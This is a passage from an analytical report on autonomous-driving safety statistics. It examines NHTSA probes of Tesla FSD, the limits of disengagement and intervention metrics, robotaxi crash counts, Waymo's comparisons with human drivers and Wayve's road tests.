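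On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla more questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) says the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard. It asks how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time remains before it disengages. Those intervals matter more to the Level 2 argument than the average time a driver spends looking at the road, because even an attentive driver may not realise that the cameras are detecting less than a human would see.

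The other investigation began on 7 October 2025 and concerns traffic violations. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and none killed. In six of the crashes, a car on FSD entered a junction against a red light and hit other vehicles. In other incidents FSD turned into oncoming lanes, crossed double yellow lines or went straight on from a turning lane.

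NHTSA wants to know whether such moves "forestall the driver's supervision" by happening too unexpectedly. Some of the cars had apparently stopped at the red light and then set off again. A driver who has just watched the car stop correctly has little reason to expect this. At a modest acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the car covers 9 metres in three seconds, which can be enough to put it in the path of crossing traffic. In that time the driver has to notice the movement, realise that the light is still red and brake.

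Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers that the car can't drive itself and that they must be ready to intervene (Ott 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). Many drivers in the reported accidents said the car gave no warning before behaving erratically. Their accounts may be self-serving, since they are responsible for the driving, but Tesla's logs should show whether they are right.

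NHTSA has asked Tesla for those logs. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent on 3 December, required Tesla to provide a timeline for each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, and to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened. By then the agency had 62 complaints, up from 44 when the investigation opened, as well as 14 crash reports from manufacturers and 4 media reports. Tesla had until 23 February 2026 to respond, according to Ott. NHTSA has not publicly announced an upgrade, a closure or a recall since then.

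### Why a good average does not rule out a defect

Tesla could be right about its overall collision rate even if FSD has a defect that needs fixing. FSD had 382 major collisions in North America in the first ten months of 2025. Chance alone could easily move that count by 38 in either direction, so nine additional crashes in poor visibility would not noticeably change the overall rate.

A defect can also affect only a very small part of the road network. Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which led NHTSA to suspect a repeatable fault. Tesla has since taken action there. If cars on FSD crossed a junction like this 100 times a day and ran the red light once in every 50 crossings, they would run about 600 red lights in ten months. If drivers or luck prevented a crash 99 times out of 100, about six crashes would result, less than 2% of the national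 total. Yet that is one crash for every 5,000 crossings, so someone who used FSD to cross the junction twice a day could expect to crash there about once in seven years.

The 58 reported incidents among 2.9 million equipped vehicles do not show that FSD is worse than manual driving overall, because people run red lights too and nobody knows how many FSD violations go unreported. To judge a suspected defect, NHTSA needs the number of times FSD failed in the relevant situation and the number of times it handled it safely, such as the miles driven in glare or the red lights at which it stopped. NHTSA has asked Tesla for total miles in each driving mode, which would help, but these totals do not separate out miles driven in glare or count red lights.

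## Driver interventions as a measure of the system alone

Collision counts include only the errors that supervising drivers missed or could not correct. Interventions are the main evidence of the errors that drivers did correct, so they could help estimate how the system would perform alone. However, drivers take over for many reasons, most of them unrelated to an impending crash.

### What counts as an intervention

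Drivers may intervene for comfort when the car brakes too sharply, for navigation when it is in the wrong lane for an exit, or for legal reasons when it is about to enter a bus lane. A few interventions prevent imminent danger. *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much* (Lambert, 2026) reports a driver's account of a car on version 14.3.7 that failed to stop at an active rail crossing and nearly drove into a train.

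Suppose a driver covers 1,000 miles and takes over 20 times for comfort, 10 times for navigation, 4 times to prevent a traffic offence and once to avoid a crash. The company could truthfully report about 29 miles between interventions if it counts all of them, 200 miles if it counts only those that prevented an offence or a crash, or 1,000 miles if it counts only the one that avoided a crash.

The categories also overlap. Running a stop sign is an offence even on an empty road, where it harms nobody, and it can kill someone on a busy one. The FSD Community Tracker, a volunteer project, counts both cases as "critical" disengagements, along with driving on the wrong side of the road and other unsafe actions. It classes being in the wrong lane and problems with merging as non-critical.

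### California's disengagement reports

For about a decade, California required companies testing autonomous cars to report their disengagements every year. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement meant switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. This definition excluded takeovers for comfort, but each company had to judge when safety required a takeover.

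That judgement could change the rate greatly. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, noted that Google's first report listed 341 disengagements. Google attributed 272 to failures of the technology, such as broken wires or odd sensor readings, and its drivers had taken over in the other 69 for safety reasons. Google replayed those 69 in simulation and concluded that the car would have hit something in 13 of them. Over about 424,000 miles, the rate is one event every 1,240 miles if all disengagements count, every 6,150 miles if only the 69 count, and every 32,600 miles if only the 13 simulated collisions count.

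Companies also tested on different roads and gave their drivers different instructions. A company testing in central San Francisco could easily report more disengagements than one testing a worse system on quiet suburban streets. Some of the companies' explanations were so vague that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) made eight companies, including Waymo, GM Cruise and Zoox, clarify their 2017 reports, according to Consumer Watchdog.

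In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) call it wrong and potentially dangerous to treat disengagements per mile as a measure of safety. One reason they give is that it rewards companies for lowering the rate rather than making their cars safer. A company could lower the rate by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over. They still consider the trend in disengagements useful for planning tests, and fit growth models to it.

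The rule applied only to cars with a testing permit, so it did not cover Waymo's commercial service or Tesla customers' cars, which are Level 2. On 28 April 2026 the DMV adopted regulations that end the reports. Companies must now report total miles, system failures, and cases where a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane. For test cars, they must also report hard braking, defined as slowing by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second.

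Every company can measure hard braking the same way, which should make the figures easier to compare. But the rule covers only roads with a speed limit of 35 miles an hour or more, and it misses errors that involve no braking, such as driving straight through a red light. Companies must still report when a test driver takes over because of a system failure, but a failure is defined as a malfunction that prevents reliable driving "on a sustained basis". A single bad decision by a working network probably doesn't qualify, so California may now get less information about the errors that matter most for an end-to-end policy.

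### The volunteer tracker

The FSD Community Tracker is the main public source on how often Tesla's customers intervene. Volunteers log problems on the car's screen as they happen and upload them later, and the site recognises the top contributors each week (Fortune, 2025).

In *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, a blog analysis of the data up to June 2026, Roth found records from 387 testers. The figures below are for the release with the most data in each major version, except for the last row.

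| Release | Miles per critical disengagement |
|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | 128 |
| 11.4.4 | 208 |
| 12.6.4 | 209 |
| 13.2.9 | 395 |
| 14.2.2.5 | 1,051 |
| All of version 14, to June 2026 | about 1,950 |

The improvement since version 12 is large, and changes in who took part probably don't explain all of it. Its exact size is less certain, because the average for version 14 includes 14.1, which Tesla gave only to early-access users and which at one point showed 9,300 city miles per critical disengagement, based on very few drives. Version 14 as a whole looks 4.9 times better than 13.2.9, but 14.2.2.5 looks only 2.7 times better.

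The intervention rate also depends on the mix of roads. In January 2025, the tracker showed hundreds of miles between critical disengagements overall, but Fortune reported 40 miles for city driving.

The volunteers are not a random sample of Tesla's roughly 1.7 million subscribers. Roth describes them as experienced and motivated, and they may enjoy testing the car on difficult roads or want to see it succeed. To check whether new users were distorting the results, he excluded testers with under 50 miles, and the share of drives without a critical disengagement changed by at most half a percentage point. This suggests that beginners had little effect on the sample's results, but it doesn't show that the volunteers resemble other owners.

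Roth also compared each tester's results on versions 13 and 14. Of the 17 testers with usable data on both, 12 did at least as well on version 14. The comparison includes only testers who had at least one critical disengagement on each version, so it excludes those whose problems disappeared altogether. In 76% of the version 14 records, the tester had never had a critical disengagement.

### Tesla's fixed routes in six European cities

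Tesla published a more controlled test in its Article 39 dossier. From June to November 2025, trained drivers repeatedly drove one route in each of six cities (Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen) with FSD on. Tesla had marked places along each route where the car would face a particular task, such as a roundabout or a crosswalk. The car failed a task if the driver considered a takeover necessary for safety or to prevent a traffic violation.

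| Task | Tests | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 73,230 | 572 | 0.8% |
| Crosswalk | 47,474 | 161 | 0.3% |
| Traffic light | 34,024 | 846 | 2.5% |
| Roundabout | 6,974 | 74 | 1.1% |
| Stop sign | 2,707 | 191 | 7.1% |
| Keeping out of a bus lane | 1,329 | 95 | 7.1% |
| Giving way to a tram | 1,181 | 0 | 0% |
| All 24 types | 233,021 | 2,267 | 1.0% |

Tesla emphasises the overall pass rate of more than 99%, but the cars faced a test roughly every 100 metres over 611 runs totalling about 22,900 km. At that frequency, a 1% failure rate means one failed test every 10 km, or about every 19 minutes at the route times Tesla gives. The pass rate also depends on which tasks Tesla chose to count. The car failed only 8 of 18,749 tests at bus stops, so adding more bus stops would raise the overall rate without making the car better.

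A single takeover at a junction with a traffic light and a crosswalk may fail three tests. If that were typical, one failed test every 10 km would mean about one takeover every 30 km. But Tesla counted only takeovers at the marked places, so the true number of takeovers could be higher.

Tesla chose the routes for their difficulty, so ordinary European driving should produce fewer failures per kilometre. It also says it had not trained FSD on these routes. It doesn't name the software version, and there were probably several releases over the six months, so readers can't tell whether the failures became rarer.

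The cars drove the same six routes repeatedly, so the results are less precise than the number of tests suggests. Tesla's confidence intervals treat every test as independent, but a network that misreads one bus lane may misread it on every run. In one group of daytime results, apparently from a single city, the car failed 58 of 291 bus-lane tests. Those 58 failures are more than half of all the bus-lane failures in the study.

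Tesla reports no safety-critical events in any of the tests. This is consistent with over 2,000 failures if most of them were minor violations, or if drivers intervened before anything serious could happen. The system would be fairly safe alone in the first case but might not be in the second. Tesla could show which case applies by publishing the reason for each takeover and an estimate of what would have happened without it.

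### Replaying a takeover in simulation

To make that estimate, a developer starts a simulation from the sensor data recorded just before the driver took over and lets the network keep driving. The simulator moves the other vehicles and pedestrians, and the developer checks whether the car hits anything and how hard. Repeating the simulation with small changes in speed and position gives a probability of a crash instead of a single yes or no.

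Small errors in the simulation can change the result. Suppose a car is travelling at 54 km/h towards stopped traffic 30 metres ahead when the driver takes over. In the replay, the network starts braking half a second later, at 6 metres per second squared, and stops after about 26 metres. If it had started braking after a full second, it would have needed about 34 metres to stop and would have hit the traffic at 24 km/h.

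An end-to-end policy makes such errors more likely because it needs realistic camera images, not just a list of object positions. Once the simulated car leaves the recorded path, the simulator has to generate the images the car's cameras would have captured. If a pedestrian looks slightly clearer in those images than in reality, the network may react too early.

The developer also has to make assumptions about how other people would have behaved. The recording shows a cyclist responding to a car that a human had just steered away. Without the takeover, the cyclist might have avoided the collision by swerving or braking. A simulation will predict too many crashes if its other road users never react, and too few if they always react perfectly.

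The system's estimated safety depends heavily on these assumptions. Roth divides Tesla's 5.3 million miles per major collision by the tracker's 1,950 miles and gets about 2,700 critical disengagements for every major collision. If one in 100 of those disengagements prevented a major collision, the system alone would have about 5.3 major collisions per million miles, ten times the rate for manual driving in Tesla's dossier. At one in 10,000, its rate would be about half the manual rate, and the two rates would be equal at about one in 1,600.

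This is only an illustration, since the volunteers' rate may differ from the fleet's. With enough replays, Tesla could estimate the share itself. By the rule of three, 4,800 replays without a major collision would put the share below one in 1,600 with 95% confidence. At the tracker's rate, Tesla's customers would have that many critical disengagements in less than a day. It would be harder to show that the simulator wouldn't miss a real crash even once in 1,600 replays.

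### Needless takeovers and missed errors

Intervention counts can make a system look more or less dangerous than it is. They overstate the danger when a nervous driver takes over although the car would have coped. If Google's simulations were right, most of the 69 safety takeovers in its report were unnecessary in this way. Counts understate the danger when the driver doesn't notice an error, or notices it too late to prevent it. If the car runs a stop sign without consequence, for example, the error may never be recorded.

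Missed errors and needless takeovers don't reliably cancel out in the intervention count. Suppose a system makes 100 dangerous errors per million miles. Drivers catch 90 of them and take over needlessly 900 times, making 990 interventions. As they come to trust the system, they catch only 80 errors and make 400 needless takeovers. Interventions fall by about half, to 480, although the system hasn't improved and twice as many dangerous errors go uncorrected. Zhao and colleagues expect this kind of change, because better software probably makes drivers less able to take over when they need to.

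Tesla gave drivers a further reason not to intervene when version 14.3.3 added a display of the distance since the last intervention and the driver's longest streak, according to TeslaOracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3*. InsideEVs' *Critics Slam Tesla's Gamification Of FSD As Driver Hits 25,000-Mile Streak* reports that one owner, David Moss, reached a streak of 25,000 miles in August 2026. At the tracker's average for version 14, the chance of driving that far without a critical disengagement would be about 1 in 370,000.

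Moss may drive on easier roads than the volunteers, or he may tolerate errors that they would correct. One of his videos shows the car driving over a huge pothole and through a do-not-enter sign. Other owners have found ways to take control without ending a streak, such as unbuckling the seat belt or pressing the park button while the car is moving. If Tesla counts interventions the way the display does, it will miss these takeovers too.

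### What Tesla publishes about interventions

Tesla has this information for its whole fleet but publishes mostly relative improvements. In 2024 it announced about three times as many miles between "necessary interventions" for version 12.5.2. Electrek pointed out that Tesla had never released the underlying mileage, so the baseline for that comparison was unknown to the public. Fortune reported in 2025 that Musk still refused to share Tesla's internal data.

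Tesla then claimed that version 13 would go 5 to 6 times as far between necessary interventions as version 12.5. Electrek (2025) compared this claim with the tracker's data, in which version 13 averaged 489 miles between critical disengagements and version 12.5 averaged 183, a ratio of 2.7. The version 13 figure came from only about 16,000 miles, or some 33 events, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 350 to 700 miles. A fivefold improvement would require 915 miles. The volunteers' data therefore don't support Tesla's claim, although Tesla may define a necessary intervention differently or have measured it on other roads.

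Electrek also reports that Elluswamy wants FSD to go as far between critical interventions as humans go between collisions before it drives unsupervised. Using RAND's figure of one reported crash per 526,000 miles, version 14 would still have to improve about 270-fold on the tracker's average. The target may be stricter than necessary, since many critical interventions don't prevent a crash. But drivers could also bring the average closer to the target by intervening less.

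Tesla usually publishes only ratios, but outsiders can calculate a rate per kilometre from the fixed-route failures. For customers' cars, the dossier cites "disengagement rate improvements" as further evidence that FSD is getting safer and refers readers to its fourth study, which contains only the counts of driver fatigue.

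## Tesla's robotaxis and the removal of the driver

Removing the supervising driver is the most direct way to find out how a system drives alone. Tesla has been doing this in stages since June 2025, so its robotaxi service is the first real test of whether FSD's record under supervision holds without it.

### From monitored cars to empty ones

Tesla launched the service in Austin with about a dozen cars, each carrying a human safety monitor, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Because the monitor sat in the passenger seat, ArenaEV explains, the cars fell into a higher class of automation, and Tesla had to report their crashes under the federal rules for driverless systems.

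On 22 January 2026 Tesla began running some cars with no employee inside. It started unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston in April and in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, according to The Standard's *Musk's Tesla revenue beats estimates as deliveries rebound, energy storage grows* (2026). The driverless fleet was still small in June, when Electrek reported that Tesla had authorisation for 42 vehicles in Texas and only 14 were running unsupervised. By 25 October the state register listed 970 Tesla vehicles, including 463 Cybercabs, according to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026).

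The Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, began carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September. NHTSA said the next day that it was evaluating the rollout (Stanciuc, 2026, *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*). The agency wants to know how Tesla certified a car that lacks controls federal standards require (Clubic, 2026, *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027*). In the San Francisco Bay Area, every Tesla robotaxi still has a safety driver, because Tesla does not want to give California's DMV its data. Customers' own cars will not drive unsupervised before the second quarter of 2027, and then only inside the robotaxi service areas.

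A Tesla robotaxi can have a human driver even when nobody is inside. Tesla's remote operators can steer, brake and accelerate the car, whereas other companies' remote staff usually only advise the software, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In July 2025 a monitor asked for help, and the remote operator who took over drove the car up a kerb and into a metal fence. In January 2026 another remote operator drove a car into a construction barricade at about 9 miles an hour.

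Motorhead found five crashes of this kind in NHTSA's data, three of them since 22 January. In four, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took control. Remote operators probably drive a very small share of the miles, so five of 43 robotaxi crashes is a lot, although operators take over where the network is stuck. A car that stops safely and then gets help has done what Level 4 requires, so these crashes don't prove that the service falls short of Level 4. But the service's miles test the network together with its remote operators.

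### Musk's mileage thresholds

Electrek reported that in January 2026 Musk raised his estimate of the driving data needed for safe unsupervised FSD from 6 billion miles to 10 billion, after Tesla missed its end-of-2025 target.

A threshold of this sort can support a claim about coverage. If a type of hazard occurs once every x miles on average, the chance that the fleet never meets it in 10 billion miles is e^(−10 billion/x). That chance is 5% when x is about 3.3 billion, so after 10 billion miles the fleet has very probably met any given type of hazard that occurs more often than once every 3.3 billion miles. After 6 billion miles, the limit is once every 2 billion miles.

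Rare hazards can still be a problem if there are many different kinds. Under the Good-Turing estimate, the rate at which new kinds appear is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the distance driven. If 5,000 kinds of hazard had each appeared once in 10 billion miles, the fleet would meet a new kind about every 2 million miles, which is about how often manually driven Teslas have a major collision. Tesla has not published such a count, and the count would depend on how finely it divided hazards into kinds.

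A car encountering a hazard also doesn't mean that Tesla's filters saved the clip, that the network learned from it, or that the car can now handle it. Tesla does not seem to have treated 10 billion miles as a requirement for removing supervision. It took the monitors out of its first robotaxis months before the fleet reached that total, and customers still had to supervise their cars when the fleet reached 18 billion miles.

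### From 14 crashes to 43

By mid-January 2026 the robotaxis had been in 14 reported crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, according to Fortune (2026). The 95% Poisson interval for that count is 7.7 to 23.5, so the true rate could plausibly be from one crash every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000. All 14 crashes happened while Tesla was still using monitors, so they are not evidence about driverless cars.

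Motorhead's count in November has 43 crashes, 19 with a monitor and 24 without. It covers crashes up to September, when the driverless cars had gone nearly 2 million miles. (Dividing the 24 crashes by the 10 million miles that Tesla announced in December would be wrong, because the crash reports for October and November are missing.)

| Cars | Reported crashes | Miles | Miles per crash (95% interval) |
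|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, to mid-January 2026 | 14 | about 800,000 | 57,000 (34,000–105,000) |
| Without monitors, to September 2026 | 24 | about 2 million | 83,000 (56,000–130,000) |

The driverless cars' crash rate is about 0.7 times the monitored cars', with an interval from roughly 0.35 to 1.4, so removing the monitors did not cause a large jump in reported crashes. The comparison is rough because the software and the cities also changed, and because Fortune describes the early mileage as "paid miles". If that mileage excludes empty driving, and the cars drove as far empty as with passengers, the ratio would be about 1.4. Even then, the data would rule out an increase close to tenfold.

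Motorhead argues that driverless crashes have grown faster than miles, because they rose from three a month from May to July to nine in August and six in September. Tesla's mileage figures suggest that miles grew faster. The fleet had driven about 380,000 miles by 22 July and passed 1 million by 3 September, according to *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026). There were 9 crashes in roughly the first 400,000 miles and 15 in the next 1.5 million. The crash rate probably fell by about half, though with so few crashes, much of the drop could be due to chance.

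According to the same data, Tesla's driverless cars had around eight reported crashes by the time of the July claim of "zero notable incidents", which Compton reported. "Notable" must therefore exclude at least the minor crashes.

### Why these figures look so bad beside FSD's

Tesla's October safety report gave a rate of one major collision every 6 million miles for cars on supervised FSD. The rate of one crash every 83,000 miles is about 70 times higher, but the two can't be compared directly because they count different things.

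The largest difference is severity. The federal rules for driverless cars cover scrapes far too minor to set off an airbag. Across the 43 robotaxi reports, the median speed before the crash was 1 mile an hour, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026) gives a top speed of 29 miles an hour before a crash. One Cybercab drove into a water-filled pothole in a car park at 5 miles an hour.

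The roads differ too. None of the 43 crashes happened on a highway, whereas most of the supervised miles in Tesla's dossier were driven on highways. Many minor crashes are also the fault of others. In two of the four Cybercab crashes in the robotaxi data, another vehicle hit a Cybercab that had stopped. Tesla's major collisions also include some caused by other drivers, so this doesn't bias the comparison by itself, but a low threshold for counting crashes includes many minor ones that are weak evidence of how well the network drives.

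The popular claim that the robotaxis crash four times as often as humans also fails to account for severity. Fortune bases it on Tesla's own metrics, which imply that the average US driver has a minor collision about every 220,000 miles, compared with a crash every 57,000 miles for the robotaxis. But most of the 43 robotaxi crashes probably wouldn't count as minor collisions, which require a change in speed of 8 km/h (about 5 mph). A car moving at 1 mph can hardly reach that unless something hits it.

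A fair comparison of robotaxis with human drivers would use the same severity threshold for both, cover the same types of road in the same cities, and correct the human figures for unreported crashes.

### Tesla's count of zero

In October Tesla published its own comparison, a Robotaxi Safety Report covering 3.1 million driverless miles from 22 January to 18 October, about 2.1 million of them in Austin. Tesla reported no injuries caused by a robotaxi, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 airbag crashes and 0.52 collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist over the same distance.

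If those estimates are right, average drivers would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of causing no injury crashes and a 1.7% chance of causing no airbag crashes. The pedestrian result shows almost nothing, because average drivers would have a 59% chance of the same record.

However, the injury count includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made first contact. Tesla Mag describes a crash that this rule excludes, in which a third vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign and an occupant of the third vehicle went to hospital. The robotaxi could hardly have prevented it. But the same rule should apply to human drivers, and if Tesla did not apply it to them, the expected number of 9.1 injury crashes is too high. If humans make first contact in half of their injury crashes, the expected number is about 4.6, and the chance of seeing none at the human rate rises to 1%. Tesla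 could instead count every injury crash for both robotaxis and humans. With one crash against 9.1, the ratio would be 0.11, with an interval reaching up to 0.61, which is still better than average human driving.

The report leaves out miles driven with a monitor on board and the Cybercabs with steering wheels that employees test. Those test cars had four reported crashes in September. Two involved minor injuries, and one happened at 53 miles an hour on a highway in Philadelphia. Tesla redacted the descriptions, so outsiders can't tell who was at fault.

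### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo has far more driverless miles than Tesla and a better method of comparison. It had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026 and adds about 50 million each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

Waymo counts its own crashes from its reports to NHTSA and human drivers' crashes from police records in the areas where it operates. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* (2026) explains that Waymo weights the human data by location and road type, leaves out freeways and adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes. It then compares crashes of the same severity, regardless of fault. The table also includes an independent IIHS study, which TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes.

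| Comparison | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo: injury crashes, five metropolitan areas | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo: injury crashes, Phoenix only | 68.6 million | 0.58 | 1.98 | −71% |
| IIHS: crashes a human would probably report | about 50 million | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The Phoenix figures in *Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) show why robotaxis should be compared with human drivers in the same city. The human crash rate in Phoenix is about half the rate for all five areas combined, so a company that drove mostly in Phoenix and used the combined benchmark would appear much safer than it was.

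Chance adds little error to the main result. The rates imply about 182 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,023, so the reduction is between 79% and 85%. For crashes with serious injuries or deaths, Waymo reports a 95% reduction, or 55 fewer crashes. That implies about 3 crashes where 58 were expected, and the range is wider, from 85% to 99%.

Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected. Rear-end crashes fell much less, by 44% in the figures by crash type that Waymo published earlier in the year. A real improvement in driving should produce this pattern, because a car can do more to avoid entering an intersection at the wrong moment than to avoid being hit from behind.

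In an earlier version, published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, a Waymo team also found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections (Kusano et al., 2025, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*). The result has held up while the mileage grew almost fivefold.

Waymo did the main calculation itself, and critics can question its assumptions, including the correction for unreported crashes. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) puts this correction at 32%. If that means Waymo assumes 32% of human injury crashes go unreported, removing the correction lowers the human rate to 2.56 per million miles, and the reduction is still 74%.

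Empty cars are another difficulty, since a robotaxi with no one inside has no occupants to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. David Zipper of MIT, quoted in Fortune, asked whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than the same trip with a human driver, and empty miles also affect the answer to that question. If each mile with a passenger requires another mile without one, the injury crash rate per passenger mile doubles to 1.34 per million, which is still 64% below the human rate per mile driven.

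IIHS found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, nearly the same as Waymo's own figure, but its data end in 2024. In Austin, it found a crash rate 4% higher than for human drivers. Waymo had not yet opened its service to the public there, so that result probably comes from few miles. Neither comparison includes snow, and Waymo acknowledges that it can't adjust for some factors, such as the time of day. The human benchmark also includes old cars and drunk drivers, so sober people in new cars would have a lower crash rate than the benchmark.

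Some harms don't appear in crash rates. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) mentions robotaxis that block ambulances or pass stopped school buses. NHTSA warned in July that it had found a pattern of driverless cars interfering with emergency responders. In May, Waymo paused its freeway service to fix how its cars handle construction sites, although NHTSA's data showed no such crashes in Phoenix.

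Waymo's software has components that engineers can check separately, unlike a purely end-to-end policy. Tesla can copy Waymo's statistical method, but it can't use Waymo's results as evidence for its own network.

### What the supervised record shows about a driverless service

Waymo calls the idea of evolving a driver-assistance system into full self-driving a "false summit", according to *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026). Waymo has a commercial reason to think so, but the statistics partly support its view.

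Unless supervising drivers cause more crashes than they prevent, the same software on the same roads should crash at least as often without them. A poor supervised record would therefore be strong evidence against removing the driver. A good record puts an upper limit on how often the software makes sudden errors that nobody can catch, but it shows much less about the errors that drivers usually correct.

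In Tesla's 2025 dossier, cars on supervised FSD had 240 major collisions in 706 million miles off highways, or 0.34 per million. At that rate, the robotaxis would be expected to have about one in their first 3.1 million driverless miles, with about a 35% chance of having none. They had no airbag deployments, which is nearly the same measure. The record so far is consistent with a service as safe as supervised FSD, but also with one that has nearly three times as many major collisions per mile. At the manual driving rate of 0.70 per million, the chance of having no major collisions would be 11%.

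By the rule of three, Tesla would need about 4.3 million driverless miles without a major collision to show that the collision rate is no higher than in manual driving, and 8.8 million to show that it is no higher than under supervision. Tesla may have passed the first total in November. A service exactly as safe as supervised FSD would average about three major collisions in 8.8 million miles, so one or two would not be alarming, but Tesla would then need more miles to show that the service was as safe.

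These totals assume that the robotaxis drive on a mix of roads similar to the one customers use when they are off highways. Tesla would need new figures for faster roads, and for the Cybercab, which has a different body from the cars that produced the supervised record. It would also have to measure what supervised driving never tests, such as whether the car stops in a safe place when it can't continue, how often a remote operator has to drive it, and how long passengers or an ambulance must wait for that operator.

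## Wayve's case for the safety of its AI Driver

Wayve bases its safety case on supervised tests, simulation and the design of the system, because the first customer cars with its AI Driver are not due until 2027. Tesla, by contrast, argues from billions of miles driven by its customers. Wayve's argument is harder to check than Tesla's because Wayve has published few figures on how safely its system drives.

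### Where the AI Driver runs and who supervises it

On 3 September 2026 Wayve and Uber began offering rides to the public in London. According to Wayve (2026), the electric Ford Mustang Mach-E cars can take passengers anywhere in the city except the airports. Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial (London Assembly, *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London*, 2026). A trained operator sits behind the wheel of each car.

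Press reports describe two occasions when an operator had to step in. During a demonstration two days before the launch, the operator briefly took control at a junction near Big Ben (The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*). In Whitehall, a car stopped behind a vehicle parked in the middle of the road, apparently mistaking it for the end of a queue, and the operator had to steer around it (UA.News' *Uber launches Britain’s first autonomous taxi service in London*). Without an operator, the Whitehall car would have been stuck but probably safe. It is unclear what the car near Big Ben would have done.

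Wayve plans to expand to Tokyo and then to ten more cities with Uber. *Wayve*, an unofficial guide to its technology, lists the Tokyo pilot, which also involves Nissan, for late 2026. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* reports that Nissan will also be the first carmaker to sell cars with the AI Driver. According to a funding announcement from the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, Wayve's consumer cars will start with "L2+", the industry's name for a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while they watch the road.

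| Deployment | Status in late 2026 | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| London, with Uber | Running since 3 September, up to 15 cars | Trained operator |
| Tokyo, with Uber and Nissan | Pilot planned for late 2026 | Probably a trained operator at first |
| Ten more cities, with Uber | Planned, no dates given | Not announced |
| Nissan's driver assistance | Planned for 2027 | The car's driver |

The fallback affects how far a good record in London would apply to the Nissan. If London's operators catch 99% of the network's dangerous errors and Nissan's customers catch 95%, the same software will crash five times as often in the Nissan.

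### What Wayve's road tests show

Wayve has tested in London since 2018, according to Geo News' *London's first robotaxis 'expected in months'* (2026). A Wayve job advertisement says its operators respond to hazards, evaluate the system's driving and give feedback to researchers. Wayve therefore probably has detailed records of interventions, but its accounts of the tests don't give an intervention rate.

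Wayve's largest published test is the AI-500 Roadshow. The company's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes how a single model drove in 90 cities in 90 days, across Europe, North America and Asia, without retraining for any region. Wayve had never driven the system in 62% of these cities. It had only sparse data from partners for 47% of them, and no data for 14%, or about 13 cities. The cars logged more than 10,000 hours of supervised driving, half of it in dense urban areas.

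This is good evidence that the model doesn't depend on memorising particular streets. It is much weaker evidence of safety, because Wayve doesn't report collisions, interventions or even miles driven, and doesn't say what would have counted as a failure.

At 25 miles an hour, the speed RAND used, 10,000 hours would be about 250,000 miles. Even if the cars had no crashes, the rule of three would put the upper limit on their crash rate at one every 83,000 miles, more than six times the US rate of reported crashes. Average human drivers would have a 62% chance of driving 250,000 miles without a reported crash. Doubling the assumed speed would still leave the limit at about three times the human rate. The limit would also apply to the car and its operator together.

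The London trial will do little to change this. If each of the 15 cars drives 100 miles a day, they will cover about 550,000 miles in a year. Average US drivers would have about one reported crash over that distance. The trial's crash count could reveal that the AI Driver is very dangerous, but it couldn't show that it is as safe as a human driver.

### Simulation and checks outside the network

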